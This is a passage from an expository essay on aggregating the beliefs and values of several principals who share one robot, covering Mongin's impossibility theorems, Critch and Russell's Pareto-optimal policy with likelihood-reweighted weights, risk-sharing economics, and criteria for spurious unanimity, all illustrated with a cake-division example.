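There are exceptions with three or more people. Suppose that Alice's brother also wants Alice to have the cake, with the same utilities as hers, but is 90% sure that it is green, and that Bob now thinks the two colours equally likely. If Alice and her brother have equal weights, their beliefs average to 50-50, which matches Bob's, so the group can adopt that belief and give everyone positive weight. If Bob were 70% sure of red, a group belief of 70% would still work, but Alice would need three times her brother's weight, since 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70%. The group would then be choosing weights to fit the arithmetic rather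 than to reflect what anyone deserves. Mongin's independence conditions rule out such coincidences, in which the principals' values and beliefs both overlap in the way that aggregation requires.

### The duel

A designer who doesn't know these theorems would probably average the beliefs, average the values and have the robot maximise the result. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two men who agree to fight a duel because each expects to win. In the numerical version in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021), one man fears death, the other does not mind it, and both value not fighting at 0.

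| | Value if the fearful man wins | Value if the reckless man wins | Chance that the fearful man wins | Expected value of the duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fearful man | 1 | −5 | 85% | 0.10 |
| Reckless man | 0 | 1 | 15% | 0.85 |
| Averages | 0.5 | −2 | 50% | −0.75 |

Both men want to fight, but the group formed from their averages refuses because it combines one man's belief with the other's values. Averaging only the men's own expected values, in the first two rows, gives 0.475, which favors fighting. The group's −0.75 is the average of four numbers. Two are the men's own expected values, 0.10 and 0.85. The third, 0.15, applies the fearful man's belief to the reckless man's values. The fourth applies the reckless man's belief to the fearful man's values. An 85% chance of losing 5 and a 15% chance of winning 1 come to −4.10, which outweighs the other three combined. Neither man sees the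 duel that way, because the reckless man expects the fearful man to die but does not share his fear of it.

The averages can be adjusted so that the group accepts the duel. With equal weights on values, it accepts if it gives the fearful man at least an 80% chance of winning, so adopting his belief would be enough. By the theorem, the group would then overrule both men in some other choice. Gilboa and colleagues tell the story to cast doubt on whether a group should satisfy the Pareto principle, which is a separate question from whether it can.

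### Weakening the premises

Holding the group to a weaker standard than expected utility doesn't necessarily remove the conflict with the Pareto principle. *Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty* (Chambers and Hayashi, 2006) shows that when the principals' beliefs and values differ, two of Savage's axioms, P3 and P4, each conflict with the strong Pareto principle on their own. P3 requires that if the group prefers one outcome to another for sure, it also prefers it when the choice matters only in a particular event. P4 requires that the event on which the group would rather stake a prize does not depend on what the prize is. Adding up utilities in the cake example violates both axioms. The group would split the cake for sure but give it all to Alice if it is red, which violates P3. Its apparent opinion about the colour also depends on which owner would get the cake when it is not split,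 which violates P4. The paper also shows that the conflict goes away if the group's utility may depend on the state.

Zuber assumes even less about the group. It must rank all policies consistently, treat lotteries with known odds in the standard way, and never prefer a policy whose outcome it considers worse in every state. It need not hold probabilities, and it may be wary of unknown odds, as many people are. Zuber proves that, if the principals' values are diverse, the group can satisfy the strong Pareto principle only if everyone maximises expected utility and has the same beliefs. The robot that rejected the bet suggests why letting the group do without probabilities helps so little. It preferred the half split whether the cake was red or green, so its belief about the colour played no part.

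A group could also decline to rank some policies. Suppose Alice finds every probability of red between 40% and 95% plausible, and prefers one policy to another only if it does at least as well under all of them. The colour bet is then worth anything from 12 to 28.5 to her, so she no longer prefers it to the half split's 20. If Bob's range is 5% to 60%, he no longer prefers the bet either, and there is no unanimous preference for the robot to overrule. In 2016 Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon showed that such a group can give weight to everyone only if their ranges of plausible beliefs overlap. Alice's and Bob's ranges overlap between 40% and 60%. If hers were 70% to 95% and his 5% to 30%, both would prefer the bet again, and the group would have to ignore one of them.

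Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that this result offers only fragile help to negotiators who are honest about their uncertainty. In Nakamura's model, beliefs can be more or less plausible, and a principal forgives a policy for doing slightly worse under a belief that is not very plausible. The group can give weight to everyone only if there is a belief that all the principals consider *most* plausible. If Alice's best guess is 51% and Bob's is 49%, one of them gets no weight, even if each thinks the other's figure is nearly as plausible. This is because, when the stakes are small enough, any loss under a less plausible belief is small enough to forgive, so Alice behaves almost as if her best guess were her only belief.

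Nakamura reaches the same conclusion from assumptions much weaker than the full Pareto principle. The group need only respect unanimity about sure outcomes and follow a single person's preference in matters that affect nobody else. Suppose the robot serves Alice and Bob a biscuit each, and neither cares what the other eats. Alice would rather have a plain biscuit if the cake is red than one eight times as good if it is green (0.9 × 1 against 0.1 × 8). Bob has the same preference about his own biscuit, but with the colours swapped. To follow Alice, a robot with one belief must think red at least 89% likely, and to follow Bob it must think red at most 11% likely, so it cannot follow both. Alice and Bob are not competing for anything, and neither gains from the other's mistake, so the problem is not confined to people who want to bet against each other.

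Reversing the Pareto principle does not help either. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) considers principals who may withhold judgment. It requires the group to deny that one option is at least as good as another whenever every principal denies it, and shows that this too leads to a severe impossibility.

A robot with one belief might still respect unanimity nearly all the time, or at least never violate it by much. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, measures how much freedom this would give. Suppose that when nobody prefers option Y to option X, the group may still rate X below Y, but by no more than ε. Then the group's utility function must lie within ε/2 of a weighted sum of the individual ones, so a small tolerance allows only a small departure from the sum. For Alice and Bob the tolerance would have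 to be large. Both of them rate the bet 7 points above the half split, but a robot that weights them equally and thinks the colours equally likely rates it 10 points below, which is a third of what a whole cake is worth to either of them.

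## What does a Pareto-optimal policy look like when beliefs differ?

A robot with one belief and one state-independent utility function has to turn down a bet that both of its owners, Alice and Bob, want. They could drop the requirement that the robot reason like a single person and require only that its policy be ex ante Pareto-optimal. Critch derived the form such a policy must take, and Critch and Russell restated the result later the same year. The robot still maximises a weighted sum of expected utilities, but every observation shifts the weights towards the principal who thought that observation more likely.

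### One decision, two outlooks

Critch represents each principal's outlook as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, a standard model of a decision-maker who cannot see everything. At each step the world is in some hidden state. The robot receives an observation that depends on this state, then acts, and the world moves to a new state that depends on the old one and on the action. Alice and Bob each have a POMDP containing their own probabilities for the first state, for what the robot will observe in each state, and for the effects of each action. Each POMDP also includes that principal's utility function, which assigns a number to each whole sequence of states.

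Write *b* for a principal's probabilities for the first state, *m* for those of the observations and *t* for those of the effects of actions. According to principal *j*, a complete course of events under policy π then has the probability

$$b^j(s_1)\prod_{i=1}^{n}m^j(o_i\mid s_i)\;t^j(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i)\;\pi(a_i\mid h_i),$$

where *h<sub>i</sub>* is the history at step *i*: everything the robot has observed so far and everything it has done. Alice and Bob can disagree about every factor except π, because there is only one robot and both of them know its policy. The two POMDPs must list the same actions and observations and have the same number of steps, or a policy for one would make no sense in the other. They can differ in everything else, including the hidden states. A chemist and an astrologer could share a robot if they agreed on what its sensors can register.

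In the cake example, the first state is the colour of the cake, the observation reveals it, and the second state records who got which piece.

### Where the weights come from

Each policy is a point whose coordinates are Alice's and Bob's expected utilities. Because the robot may choose randomly among policies, the attainable points fill a convex polygon, given finitely many actions, observations and steps. In the cake example, the polygon's upper right boundary connects the five deterministic policies that passed the Pareto test, at (0, 30), (18, 29), (27, 27), (29, 18) and (30, 0).

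Choose any point on this edge. The points that are better for both principals lie above it and to its right, and none of them is in the polygon. Because the polygon has no dents, we can draw a straight line through the chosen point with the whole polygon on one side and all the improvements on the other. The slope of this line gives two weights, *w*¹ for Alice and *w*² for Bob, neither of them negative, such that the chosen policy maximises the weighted sum

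$$\sum_j w^j\,\mathbb{E}^j[U^j;\pi].$$

Only the ratio of the weights matters, so we can scale them to add up to one.

The converse holds if both weights are positive. A policy that maximises the weighted sum is then Pareto-optimal, since any change that helped one principal without hurting the other would raise the sum. The converse can fail if one weight is zero. Suppose Alice were certain that the cake is red and the robot gave Bob no weight. Giving Alice the whole cake, whatever its colour, would then maximise the sum. But Alice would expect to lose nothing by letting Bob have a green cake, and Bob values that concession at 27.

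Critch and Russell's theorem allows zero weights, although their definition of Pareto-optimality excludes waste of this kind. Critch's earlier paper avoids the problem with a weaker definition, under which a policy is Pareto-optimal unless another policy is better for *both* principals. To keep the stricter definition, we can require both weights to be positive. This excludes no Pareto-optimal policy, because every Pareto-optimal point of a polygon has a supporting line with two positive weights.

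### A coin that decides whose outlook is true

The weighted sum ranks whole policies, but the robot also needs a way to choose actions after it has observed something. To derive one, Critch imagines a coin that is flipped before anything else happens, out of the robot's sight, and lands on "Alice" with probability *w*¹ and on "Bob" with probability *w*². If it lands on "Alice", the world behaves as Alice expects and her utility function determines the robot's score. If it lands on "Bob", his expectations and utility function apply instead.

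The coin and the two outlooks together make one larger POMDP with one utility function. The robot's expected score in it is the weighted sum above, so a policy maximises the sum exactly when it is optimal for the larger problem. Neither Alice nor Bob believes in the coin. It turns a question about two principals into a question about one decision-maker, which the standard theory can answer. (In both 2017 papers the formal definition multiplies the observation probabilities by the coin's chances a second time, so that they no longer add up to one. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, define the larger problem without the extra factor.)

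A single decision-maker should choose, at every history, the action with the highest expected utility given that history, on the assumption that it will also choose well later. This is Bellman's principle of optimality. The robot does not know how the coin landed, but its observations are evidence. By Bayes' rule, its probability that the coin landed on principal *j* is proportional to

$$w^j\;\mathbb{P}^j\big(o_{\le i}\mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i})\big).$$

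The second factor is principal *j*'s *likelihood*, the probability under *j*'s beliefs of what the robot has observed. The "do" means that we take the robot's actions as given, so Alice's likelihood depends on how well she predicted what the robot would see after it acted, and not on whether she predicted the action itself.

The robot's expected utility from an action is the average of Alice's expectation and Bob's, weighted by these two probabilities. The constant that makes the probabilities add up to one is the same for every action, so we can drop it. What remains is the theorem. At every history, the robot chooses

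$$\pi_i(\cdot\mid h_i)\in\operatorname*{argmax}_{\alpha}\;\sum_j w^j\;\mathbb{P}^j\big(o_{\le i}\mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i})\big)\;\mathbb{E}^j\big[U^j\mid h_i;\,a_i\sim\alpha;\,\pi_{>i}\big].$$

The formula scores each action by taking how much each principal would expect to get from it, given that principal's own beliefs updated on the history, multiplying this by the principal's initial weight and likelihood, and adding up the results. The robot takes the action with the highest score. Because the expectations depend on what the robot will do afterwards, the calculation starts at the last step and works backwards. The formula holds for any number of principals. A Pareto-optimal policy must follow it everywhere except after actions that the policy never takes, where its instructions affect no one.

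With two principals, each observation multiplies the ratio of their weights by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to it. In an example from Critch, Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen will appear tomorrow, and Bob is 80% sure that they will not. Alice's weight relative to Bob's is multiplied by 4.5 (0.9/0.2) if the Horsemen appear and by one eighth (0.1/0.8) if they do not.

If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, they have nothing to bet on. Their likelihoods are always equal and cancel out, so the weights stay constant and the robot maximises the expected value of *w*¹*U*¹ + *w*²*U*². This is Harsanyi's rule, so his theorem describes the special case of shared beliefs.

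### The cake once more

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red. The weights become 0.5 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.1, or 9 to 1. With 90% of the weight on Alice, giving her the whole cake scores 27, cutting it in half scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3. If the cake is green, the weights are reversed and Bob gets the whole cake, so the robot carries out the colour bet. Each of them also expects the reweighting to favour them. By her own beliefs, Alice expects to end up with 82% of the weight on average (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10%), and by his, Bob expects the same.

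The bet can be optimal even if the initial weights are unequal. After seeing the colour, the robot gives Alice the whole cake if her current weight is more than twice Bob's, gives it to Bob if his is more than twice hers, and otherwise cuts it in half. A red cake multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by nine, and a green one divides it by nine. The bet is therefore optimal whenever the initial ratio is between 2/9 and 9/2, or equivalently when Alice's initial weight is between 2/11 and 9/11. Outside that range, the robot follows other Pareto-optimal policies, depending on the initial weights.

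| Alice's initial weight | If red | If green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/19 | all to Bob | all to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| 1/19 to 2/11 | half each | all to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| 2/11 to 9/11 | all to Alice | all to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| 9/11 to 18/19 | all to Alice | half each | 29 | 18 |
| above 18/19 | all to Alice | all to Alice | 30 | 0 |

Alice and Bob must settle the initial weight by bargaining. At the boundary between two rows, the weight doesn't fully determine the policy. With exactly 9/11 on Alice, the robot is indifferent between the bet, the policy below it in the table, and any lottery over the two. If Alice and Bob want an even chance of each, they have to specify that too. Critch suggests changing the utility functions very slightly, so that the edge of the polygon becomes a curve and each weight picks out a single point.

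The theorem has some less obvious consequences. Suppose the kitchen is dark, the principals have equal weights, and the robot first has to decide whether to switch on the light. If it does, it will see the colour and carry out the bet, which is worth 27 to each principal. If it doesn't, the weights stay equal and its best option is to cut the cake in half, which is worth 20 to each. So it switches on the light, and it would do so even if each principal lost nearly 7 units as a result. A robot that served only Alice, or only Bob, would give up nothing to learn the colour.

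Observations unrelated to the cake can also affect how the robot divides it. Critch and Russell compare this to a bet on trivia: if two people bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959, the year matters to whoever holds the stakes. Suppose Alice starts with 80% of the weight. She thinks there is an 80% chance of rain on the day, Bob thinks there is a 40% chance, and both think the weather is unrelated to the cake's colour. If the day is dry and the cake is green, Bob gets all of it. If it rains and the cake is green, the rain doubles Alice's weight relative to Bob's, and the robot cuts the cake in half. A red cake goes to Alice either way. This policy is worth 28.6 to Alice and 23.4 to Bob. If they instead ignored the weather and drew lots between the third and fourth rows of the table, a lottery worth 28.6 to Alice would be worth only 19.8 to Bob. In Critch's reading,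 a policy is Pareto-optimal when there is no further bet that both principals would like to make and that the policy could settle.

Differences in belief also matter when the robot observes nothing. Suppose the cake is in one of two sealed boxes. Alice is 90% sure it is in the left box, and Bob is 90% sure it is in the right one. The robot can give each of them a box or promise each half of whatever the boxes contain. If it gives Alice the left box and Bob the right one, each expects a utility of 27, compared with 20 from the promise. The weights never change, so the whole gain comes from judging each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs. The robot needs no belief of its own about where the cake is.

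### Why no fixed weighting will do

A designer who knew only Harsanyi's theorem might have the robot look at the cake first and then maximise *r* times Alice's utility plus (1 − *r*) times Bob's, with *r* fixed in advance. Critch and Russell prove that no value of *r* gives both principals the 27 that each expects from the bet. Once the robot knows the colour, no uncertainty remains, so "all to Alice" scores 30*r*, the half split scores 20, and "all to Bob" scores 30(1 − *r*).

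- If *r* is below 1/3, the robot gives Bob the whole cake whatever its colour, and Alice expects 0.
- If *r* is exactly 1/3, "all to Bob" and the half split tie at 20. The robot may choose between them at random, with odds that depend on the colour, but it never gives Alice more than half. She expects at most 20.
- If *r* is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always cuts the cake in half, and each of them expects 20.
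- If *r* is exactly 2/3, Bob expects at most 20, and if it is higher he expects 0.

A fixed weighting might have allowed the bet only at the tie, where the robot could use the colour to choose between the tied options. But "all to Alice" and "all to Bob" never tie for first place, so the robot cannot alternate between them. The printed proof defines *q* as the chance that the robot gives Bob everything, but mistakenly puts Alice's maximum of 20 at *q* = 1 for both colours. She gets 20 when *q* = 0 and nothing when *q* = 1. The conclusion still holds because 20 is less than 27.

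Before anyone has seen the cake, equal weights on the two expected utilities favour the bet by 54 to 40. Fixed weights fail because the robot applies them afresh after seeing the cake, when they favour the half split by 40 to 30. Multiplying the weights by the likelihoods makes the later calculation agree with the earlier one.

### What the robot gives up

The Pareto-optimal robot takes both Alice and Bob into account, yet its policy is optimal for a single decision problem, the one with the coin. This does not contradict the impossibility theorems, because the coin is part of the state and the robot's utility function depends on how the coin landed.

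If we leave out the coin, the robot acts as if its utilities depended on the colour. With equal weights, it acts as if red and green were equally likely (0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10%) and as if it had the following utilities.

| | All to Alice | Half each | All to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 27 | 20 | 3 |
| Green | 3 | 20 | 27 |

It values the bet at 27 and the half split at 20, so it prefers the bet, as its owners do. But its utilities depend on the colour, so it violates the premise of state-independence.

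Mongin shows that this way out is always available. If utilities may depend on the state in any way, a sum with positive weights respects every unanimous preference, and the group remains an expected utility maximiser. Mongin still calls the result "unimpressive", because the group's beliefs can no longer be inferred from its choices. The robot above, for example, would make exactly the same choices if it were 90% sure of red and had utilities of 15, 11.1 and 1.7 for the three divisions of a red cake and 15, 100 and 135 for those of a green one.

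Mongin then adds enough structure to determine the beliefs. In a system devised by the economists Karni, Schmeidler and Vind, each person also reports what they would prefer if they held specified probabilities. If the group must also respect unanimity about these hypothetical preferences, a version of the paradox returns. In any set of states where people's values are diverse enough, the group again has to copy one person's relative probabilities. The robot fails this extra test. If Alice and Bob both thought red and green equally likely, they would both prefer the half split, but the robot, with the same 50-50 belief and the utilities in the table, prefers the bet.

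If the principals want a policy that both are glad to sign, it does not matter that the robot has no definite belief. But a regulator who asks the robot how likely the cake is to be red will get either two answers or an average that nobody holds.

Critch also considers treating the coin as a hypothesis about morality. Either the world works as Alice thinks and her values are the right ones to serve, or it works as Bob thinks and his are. A red cake would then be evidence that Alice's values are correct. Critch finds this reading somewhat unnatural because the coin is a fiction, but adds that many people feel they can answer moral questions by observing the world, and that updating on such a coin might feel like that from the inside. The betting interpretation is safer for Alice and Bob. The robot gives Alice a red cake because Bob agreed to it in exchange for the green ones, not because it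 has learned that her values are correct.

### The same result in risk sharing

Economists had worked out the core of this result half a century earlier, while studying insurance. Insurers who exchange risks have a total that depends on what happens, and they must agree in advance how to divide it in each case. *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market* (Borch, 1962) found that the market will not in general reach a Pareto-optimal state if every insurer takes prices as given, so the insurers have to negotiate to reach one.

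Gollier (2003), in *Who should we believe?*, gives the condition for Pareto-optimal sharing among people with different beliefs. In every state *s*, the product

$$\lambda_j\;p_j(s)\;u_j'\big(c_j(s)\big)$$

must be the same for every member *j*. Here λ is the member's Pareto weight, *p* the probability that the member gives to the state, and *u*′(*c*) the member's marginal utility, the value of a little more money on top of the share *c*. If the product were larger for Alice than for Bob, moving some money from Bob to Alice in that state would raise the weighted sum. The first two factors are the initial weight and the likelihood from Critch's theorem.

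Suppose Alice and Bob divide $100 instead of a cake, with equal weights and logarithmic utility, so the marginal utility of receiving *c* dollars is 1/*c*. The condition then makes each person's share proportional to the probability they gave the colour that occurs. Alice gets $90 if the colour is red and $10 if it is green. With shared beliefs, they would each get $50 in both cases. The division of money changes gradually as beliefs change, whereas the robot with the cake switches abruptly between three possible divisions.

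In 1968 the economist Robert Wilson called a group that shares risks in this way a *syndicate* and asked when it would choose among risky projects as a single individual would. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1981), in *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited*, illustrate the question with two members who disagree about the odds. If both have logarithmic utility, the group behaves like one person with logarithmic utility who holds the average of the members' beliefs. This is because an extra dollar in state *s* is worth (*p*₁(*s*) + *p*₂(*s*))/*x* to the group, where *x* is its total in that state, and this value is the product of one factor that depends only on the state and another that depends only on the money. If one member's utility is the square root of money instead, the value no longer separates into two such factors, and no single belief and utility function describe the group.

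Two members who disagree can therefore act as a single person would. This is consistent with the impossibility theorems, because a syndicate ranks projects only by the total they pay in each state and leaves the division to its sharing rule, while the theorems concern a group that must also rank who gets what. Gollier similarly distinguishes the risk-sharing approach from the work of Hylland and Zeckhauser and of Mongin because the risk-sharing approach allows trade.

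Gollier finds that, outside special cases like the logarithmic one, the group's utility for money depends on the state even though no member's does. Members who bear more of the risk have more influence on the group's apparent belief, and a member whom the others have fully insured has none. If a member who bears 30% of the risk thinks one state is 1% more likely than another, and everyone else thinks the two are equally likely, the group should treat the first state as 0.3% more likely.

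Wilson's theorem held that when beliefs differ, a group can act like a single individual, and so count as a syndicate, only if its sharing is linear, meaning that in each state every member's share is a straight-line function of the total. Amershi and Stoeckenius found a counterexample with three members. Two have logarithmic utility and different beliefs, and the third has square-root utility and beliefs that are the average of the other two's. The first two together act like one person with the third's beliefs, so all three form a syndicate, although their shares are not linear. *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (1983) corrected the theorem. Linear sharing is sufficient, but it is necessary only for syndicates in which every subgroup is also a syndicate.

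This matters in practice for principals who want to let others join later. A group that can be split up in any way could show a newcomer a single joint belief and a single joint utility function. In the counterexample, if one of the logarithmic members joined the other two later, those two could not do this. They would have to disclose both members' beliefs and values, even though all three will act as a single agent once the newcomer has joined.

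Work on sequences of decisions also predates the AI papers. Wilson (1967), in *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy*, solved a special case in which a syndicate pays dividends over time, and found that the group acts like an individual whose beliefs and attitude to risk can be calculated from the members' using explicit formulas. Critch's theorem covers outcomes of any kind, not only money, and applies to robots whose actions affect what they later observe.

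### What the theorem assumes

To apply the theorem, the robot must know the exact probability that each principal gives to every observation it might make, after every sequence of actions. One NeurIPS reviewer of Desai and colleagues' paper objected that people may be unwilling or unable to state their beliefs this precisely, and another pointed out that they may not have precise probabilities at all (NeurIPS, 2018).

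Rough numbers are good enough in the cake example. With equal weights, the robot would still carry out the bet if it recorded Alice's confidence in red as 80% instead of 90%. Over a long history, however, small errors can compound, because the likelihood is a product over all observations. If the robot overstated Alice's probability for each observation by just 1%, then after 1,000 observations her weight relative to Bob's would be about 21,000 times too high. Errors of this size are a real concern because Critch expects that a machine would have to learn the principals' beliefs and values instead of taking them from a written specification.

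The model also fixes the number of steps in advance, because the backward calculation has to start from a last step, and it assumes the robot has perfect memory. Tracking the weights requires storing only one running product for each principal. But the best action may depend on the whole history, both because the observations give information about the hidden state and because a principal's utility can depend on everything that has happened.

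The model also assumes that the machine is clearly separate from its environment, which Critch notes would be inappropriate for a system that others can copy or simulate. It further assumes that Bob can't take back his agreement when the cake turns out to be red, though real principals often could. Desai and colleagues ran a small grid-world experiment partly to see how a losing principal's expectations change over time.

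The NeurIPS reviewer who doubted that people could state their beliefs also doubted that they would insist on Pareto-optimality, since people often prefer a fair arrangement to an efficient one that favours someone else. The model can represent part of this objection. If Alice and Bob like sharing, they value half a cake at more than 20, and if each valued it at 28, the robot would cut the cake in half whatever colour it was. The theorem doesn't account for someone who values only the cake, expects to win the bet, and still thinks it wrong to let the robot settle it.

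## Should a unanimous choice count when it rests on contradictory beliefs?

Alice and Bob both want the colour bet, but only because they disagree about the colour. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this *spurious unanimity*, meaning agreement that rests on contradictory beliefs and opposed values that happen to cancel out. A robot with a Pareto-optimal policy treats it like any other agreement.

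### Reasons that contradict each other

*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015) argues that a planner ranking options for a group should not count a unanimous choice that rests on contradictory beliefs. (Mongin wrote the paper in 1997, and economists cited it long before a journal published it.) The argument has three premises. The planner needs reasons for ranking one option above another. People's preferences are not reasons by themselves. And the planner may use only the members' preferences and the reasons behind them, because the Pareto principle is supposed to base the group's ranking on its members' views alone.

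If the premises hold, the planner's reasons have to come from Alice's and Bob's. Alice wants the bet because she thinks the cake is probably red, and Bob wants it because he thinks the cake is probably green. The planner can't accept both reasons, and the premises provide no way to choose between them. So the planner has no reason to rank the bet above or below the half split. Mongin concludes only that the unanimous preference doesn't settle how to rank them.

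Much depends on the claim that preferences are not reasons. Mongin supports it with examples. A smoker may prefer to go on smoking although stopping would be better overall, and a taste for reading is not in itself an argument for spending public money on libraries. A defender of the Pareto principle can reply that other considerations outweigh the preferences in these cases, which doesn't show that the preferences count for nothing.

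Mongin's own example of spurious unanimity is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poor country want the bridge because they expect it to end a way of life they consider backward. The others love that way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to bring a little convenience and change nothing else. An international organisation will pay for the bridge as soon as everyone agrees. Mongin thinks the organisation should not treat their agreement as a reason to pay.

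Such agreements are easy to construct. Suppose Alice thinks the cake is 80% likely to be red and Bob thinks it is 60% likely, so both expect a red cake. A wheel stops on a star 70% of the time. Alice then gives "red cake and star" a probability of 56%, and Bob gives it 42%. Both therefore prefer giving Alice the whole cake in that event and Bob the whole cake otherwise to the reverse, because each thinks they are more likely to get the cake that way. Mongin shows that if events can be divided as finely as one likes, any difference in belief produces cases like this between people who rank some outcomes in opposite ways.

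The argument may reject too many agreements, however. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the traditional way of life and help the poor. One group wants to end the old ways and tolerates the help to the poor, while the other wants to help the poor and tolerates the loss of the old ways. They have the same beliefs but opposed reasons, and Mongin holds that the planner still should not defer to their agreement. Yet in most treaties and contracts, each side accepts clauses it dislikes to get the ones it wants, and few people would say that a planner can therefore disregard the result.

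Following people who agree in their beliefs is not always safe either. Mongin imagines an urn in which only a few of the balls are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back, and a listener asks each of them whether the number of white balls drawn was even. Someone who drew a white ball will answer "probably not", because the other person probably drew a black one. If both give that answer, the listener can infer that both drew white balls, so the number was even. Both people reasoned correctly but reached the same wrong answer. They would have corrected themselves if they had heard each other's answers, so principals whose beliefs are common knowledge should not have this problem.

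### Looking for one belief that would justify the choice

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, keep more of the Pareto principle. They compare a swap of fruit between a person who prefers apples and a person who prefers bananas with a bet between Ann and Bill. Ann and Bill bet a dollar each on whether oil will be above $100 a barrel next year. Ann thinks the chance is two thirds, and Bill thinks it is one third. The two trades are mathematically the same, but the fruit swap rests on tastes, which can't be wrong, while the bet rests on beliefs that can't both be right.

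On their definition, a policy *f* no-betting dominates a policy *g* if two conditions hold. Everyone whom the change affects prefers *f* by their own beliefs. And there is at least one probability distribution *p*₀ such that they would all still prefer *f* if they all held it:

$$\sum_s p_0(s)\,u_i(f(s))>\sum_s p_0(s)\,u_i(g(s))\quad\text{for every affected } i.$$

Nobody has to actually hold *p*₀. Alice prefers the colour bet to the half split only if red is more than 2/3 likely, and Bob only if it is less than 1/3 likely. No shared belief satisfies both conditions, so the bet doesn't dominate the half split. The half split doesn't dominate the bet either, because neither of them prefers it, so the criterion leaves the two unranked. It does rank the half split above the worst policy in the cake table, "all to Bob if red, all to Alice if green". Both prefer the half split by their own beliefs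 (20 against 3), and both would also prefer it at any shared probability of red between 1/3 and 2/3.

Gilboa and colleagues prove that a bet can never pass the test when the people making it start from certainty. Suppose they divide a fixed amount of one good, none of them likes risk, and each starts with a share that doesn't depend on what happens. Under any one shared belief, each person would prefer the bet only if it gave them a larger share on average. The average shares can't add up to more than the total, so at least one person would turn the bet down.

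Trades that share risk can pass. In one of their examples, a computer scientist is 90% sure that her start-up will succeed but won't risk her own $1 million on it. An investor thinks the chance is only 30%, but puts up the money in return for half the profit. Despite this disagreement, either one's belief would justify the deal to both.

A contingent policy can also pass if it does more than settle a bet. Suppose the AI laboratory and the health service divide 100 hours of computing time a week. They can split the hours evenly, or they can give research 80 hours if there has been a Nobel-level discovery and 20 if there has not. An hour for patients is always worth 1 to the health service. An hour of research is worth 1 to the laboratory without a discovery and 3 after one, because the discovery opens up new work. The laboratory then prefers the contingent policy if it thinks a discovery is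 more than 25% likely, and the health service prefers it if it thinks a discovery is less than 50% likely. Any shared belief between 25% and 50% would justify the policy to both, so it passes even if the laboratory actually believes 90% and the health service 10%. If research hours were always worth 1, the laboratory would need a probability above 50% and the health service one below 50%. No shared belief could meet both conditions, so the policy would fail as a pure bet.

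The two versions of the duel also differ in whether any shared belief could make both men willing to fight. In the original, from *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004), each man values winning at 1, dying at −5 and not fighting at 0. Each therefore needs a chance above 5/6 of winning, and no shared belief can give both of them that. In Dietrich's version, the reckless man doesn't mind dying, so he will fight if he has any chance of winning. A shared belief that gives the fearful man a chance between 5/6 and 1 would make both men willing to fight, so this version passes that test.

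This result is odd. The reckless man wants to fight because he is 85% sure of winning, but the beliefs that justify the duel give him less than one chance in six. So the no-betting criterion rules out agreements that *need* contradictory beliefs, but allows some that merely rest on them. Even when the criterion rules against a duel, as it does in the original example, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler argue only that society should not use the men's agreement to justify the duel, not that it should not take place.

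Because the criterion accepts any *p*₀, a drafter could make the cake bet pass by adding a clause about an event that both principals consider impossible, such as a second cake appearing from nowhere. If that happened, each principal would get a whole cake under the contingent policy but still only half a cake under the half split. Alice and Bob both give the event zero probability, so the clause changes nothing for them. But if they shared a *p*₀ that made the event nearly certain, both would prefer the contingent policy, so it passes. Gilboa and colleagues recognise the problem and warn that the criterion requires care in defining the possible states. An AI policy covers every possible history, so it offers many places to add such a clause.

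*Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance* (Qu 2017) closes this loophole by requiring *p*₀ to match the principals' beliefs wherever they agree on an event's probability. The miracle then keeps its probability of zero, so the bet fails again. Gilboa and colleagues are more permissive for two reasons. Once it is clear that somebody is wrong, everybody may be wrong, even where they agree. Also, their second condition can be checked from utilities alone, whereas a planner must know the principals' beliefs to check Qu's.

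### Judging the choice by every belief

*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) considers a planner who is sure that some people's beliefs are distorted but can't tell whose. The planner takes each weighted average of the individuals' beliefs in turn and uses it to evaluate everyone's welfare. One option is *belief-neutral superior* to another if total welfare is at least as high under all of these averages and higher under at least one.

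For the cake, these beliefs run from a 10% to a 90% chance of red. With equal weights on Alice and Bob, the half split scores 40 and the bet scores 30 under every one of these beliefs. This criterion therefore ranks the half split as superior, even though both principals would rather bet. The no-betting criterion left the two options unranked.

The comparison requires welfare weights, and with enough weight on Alice the ranking would depend on the belief. A second version of the criterion avoids weights. An option is *belief-neutral inefficient* if, under each belief in the range, some alternative would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The alternative may vary with the belief. At a 90% chance of red, for example, the bet is worth 27 to Alice and 3 to Bob. A lottery that gives Alice the whole cake 70% of the time, and otherwise splits it equally between them, is also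 worth 27 to Alice but is worth 6 to Bob. Such an improvement exists at every probability in the range, so the bet is belief-neutral inefficient.

The motivating example is a story about two economists, Joseph Stiglitz and Robert Wilson. Stiglitz was 90% sure that a pillow had a natural filling, and Wilson was 90% sure that it did not. They bet $100, knowing that they would have to cut the pillow open to find out and that the winner would pay $50 to replace it. Each expected to gain $35, but together they would lose $50 whoever was right. The same problem arises when the robot pays to light the dark kitchen just to settle its owners' bet.

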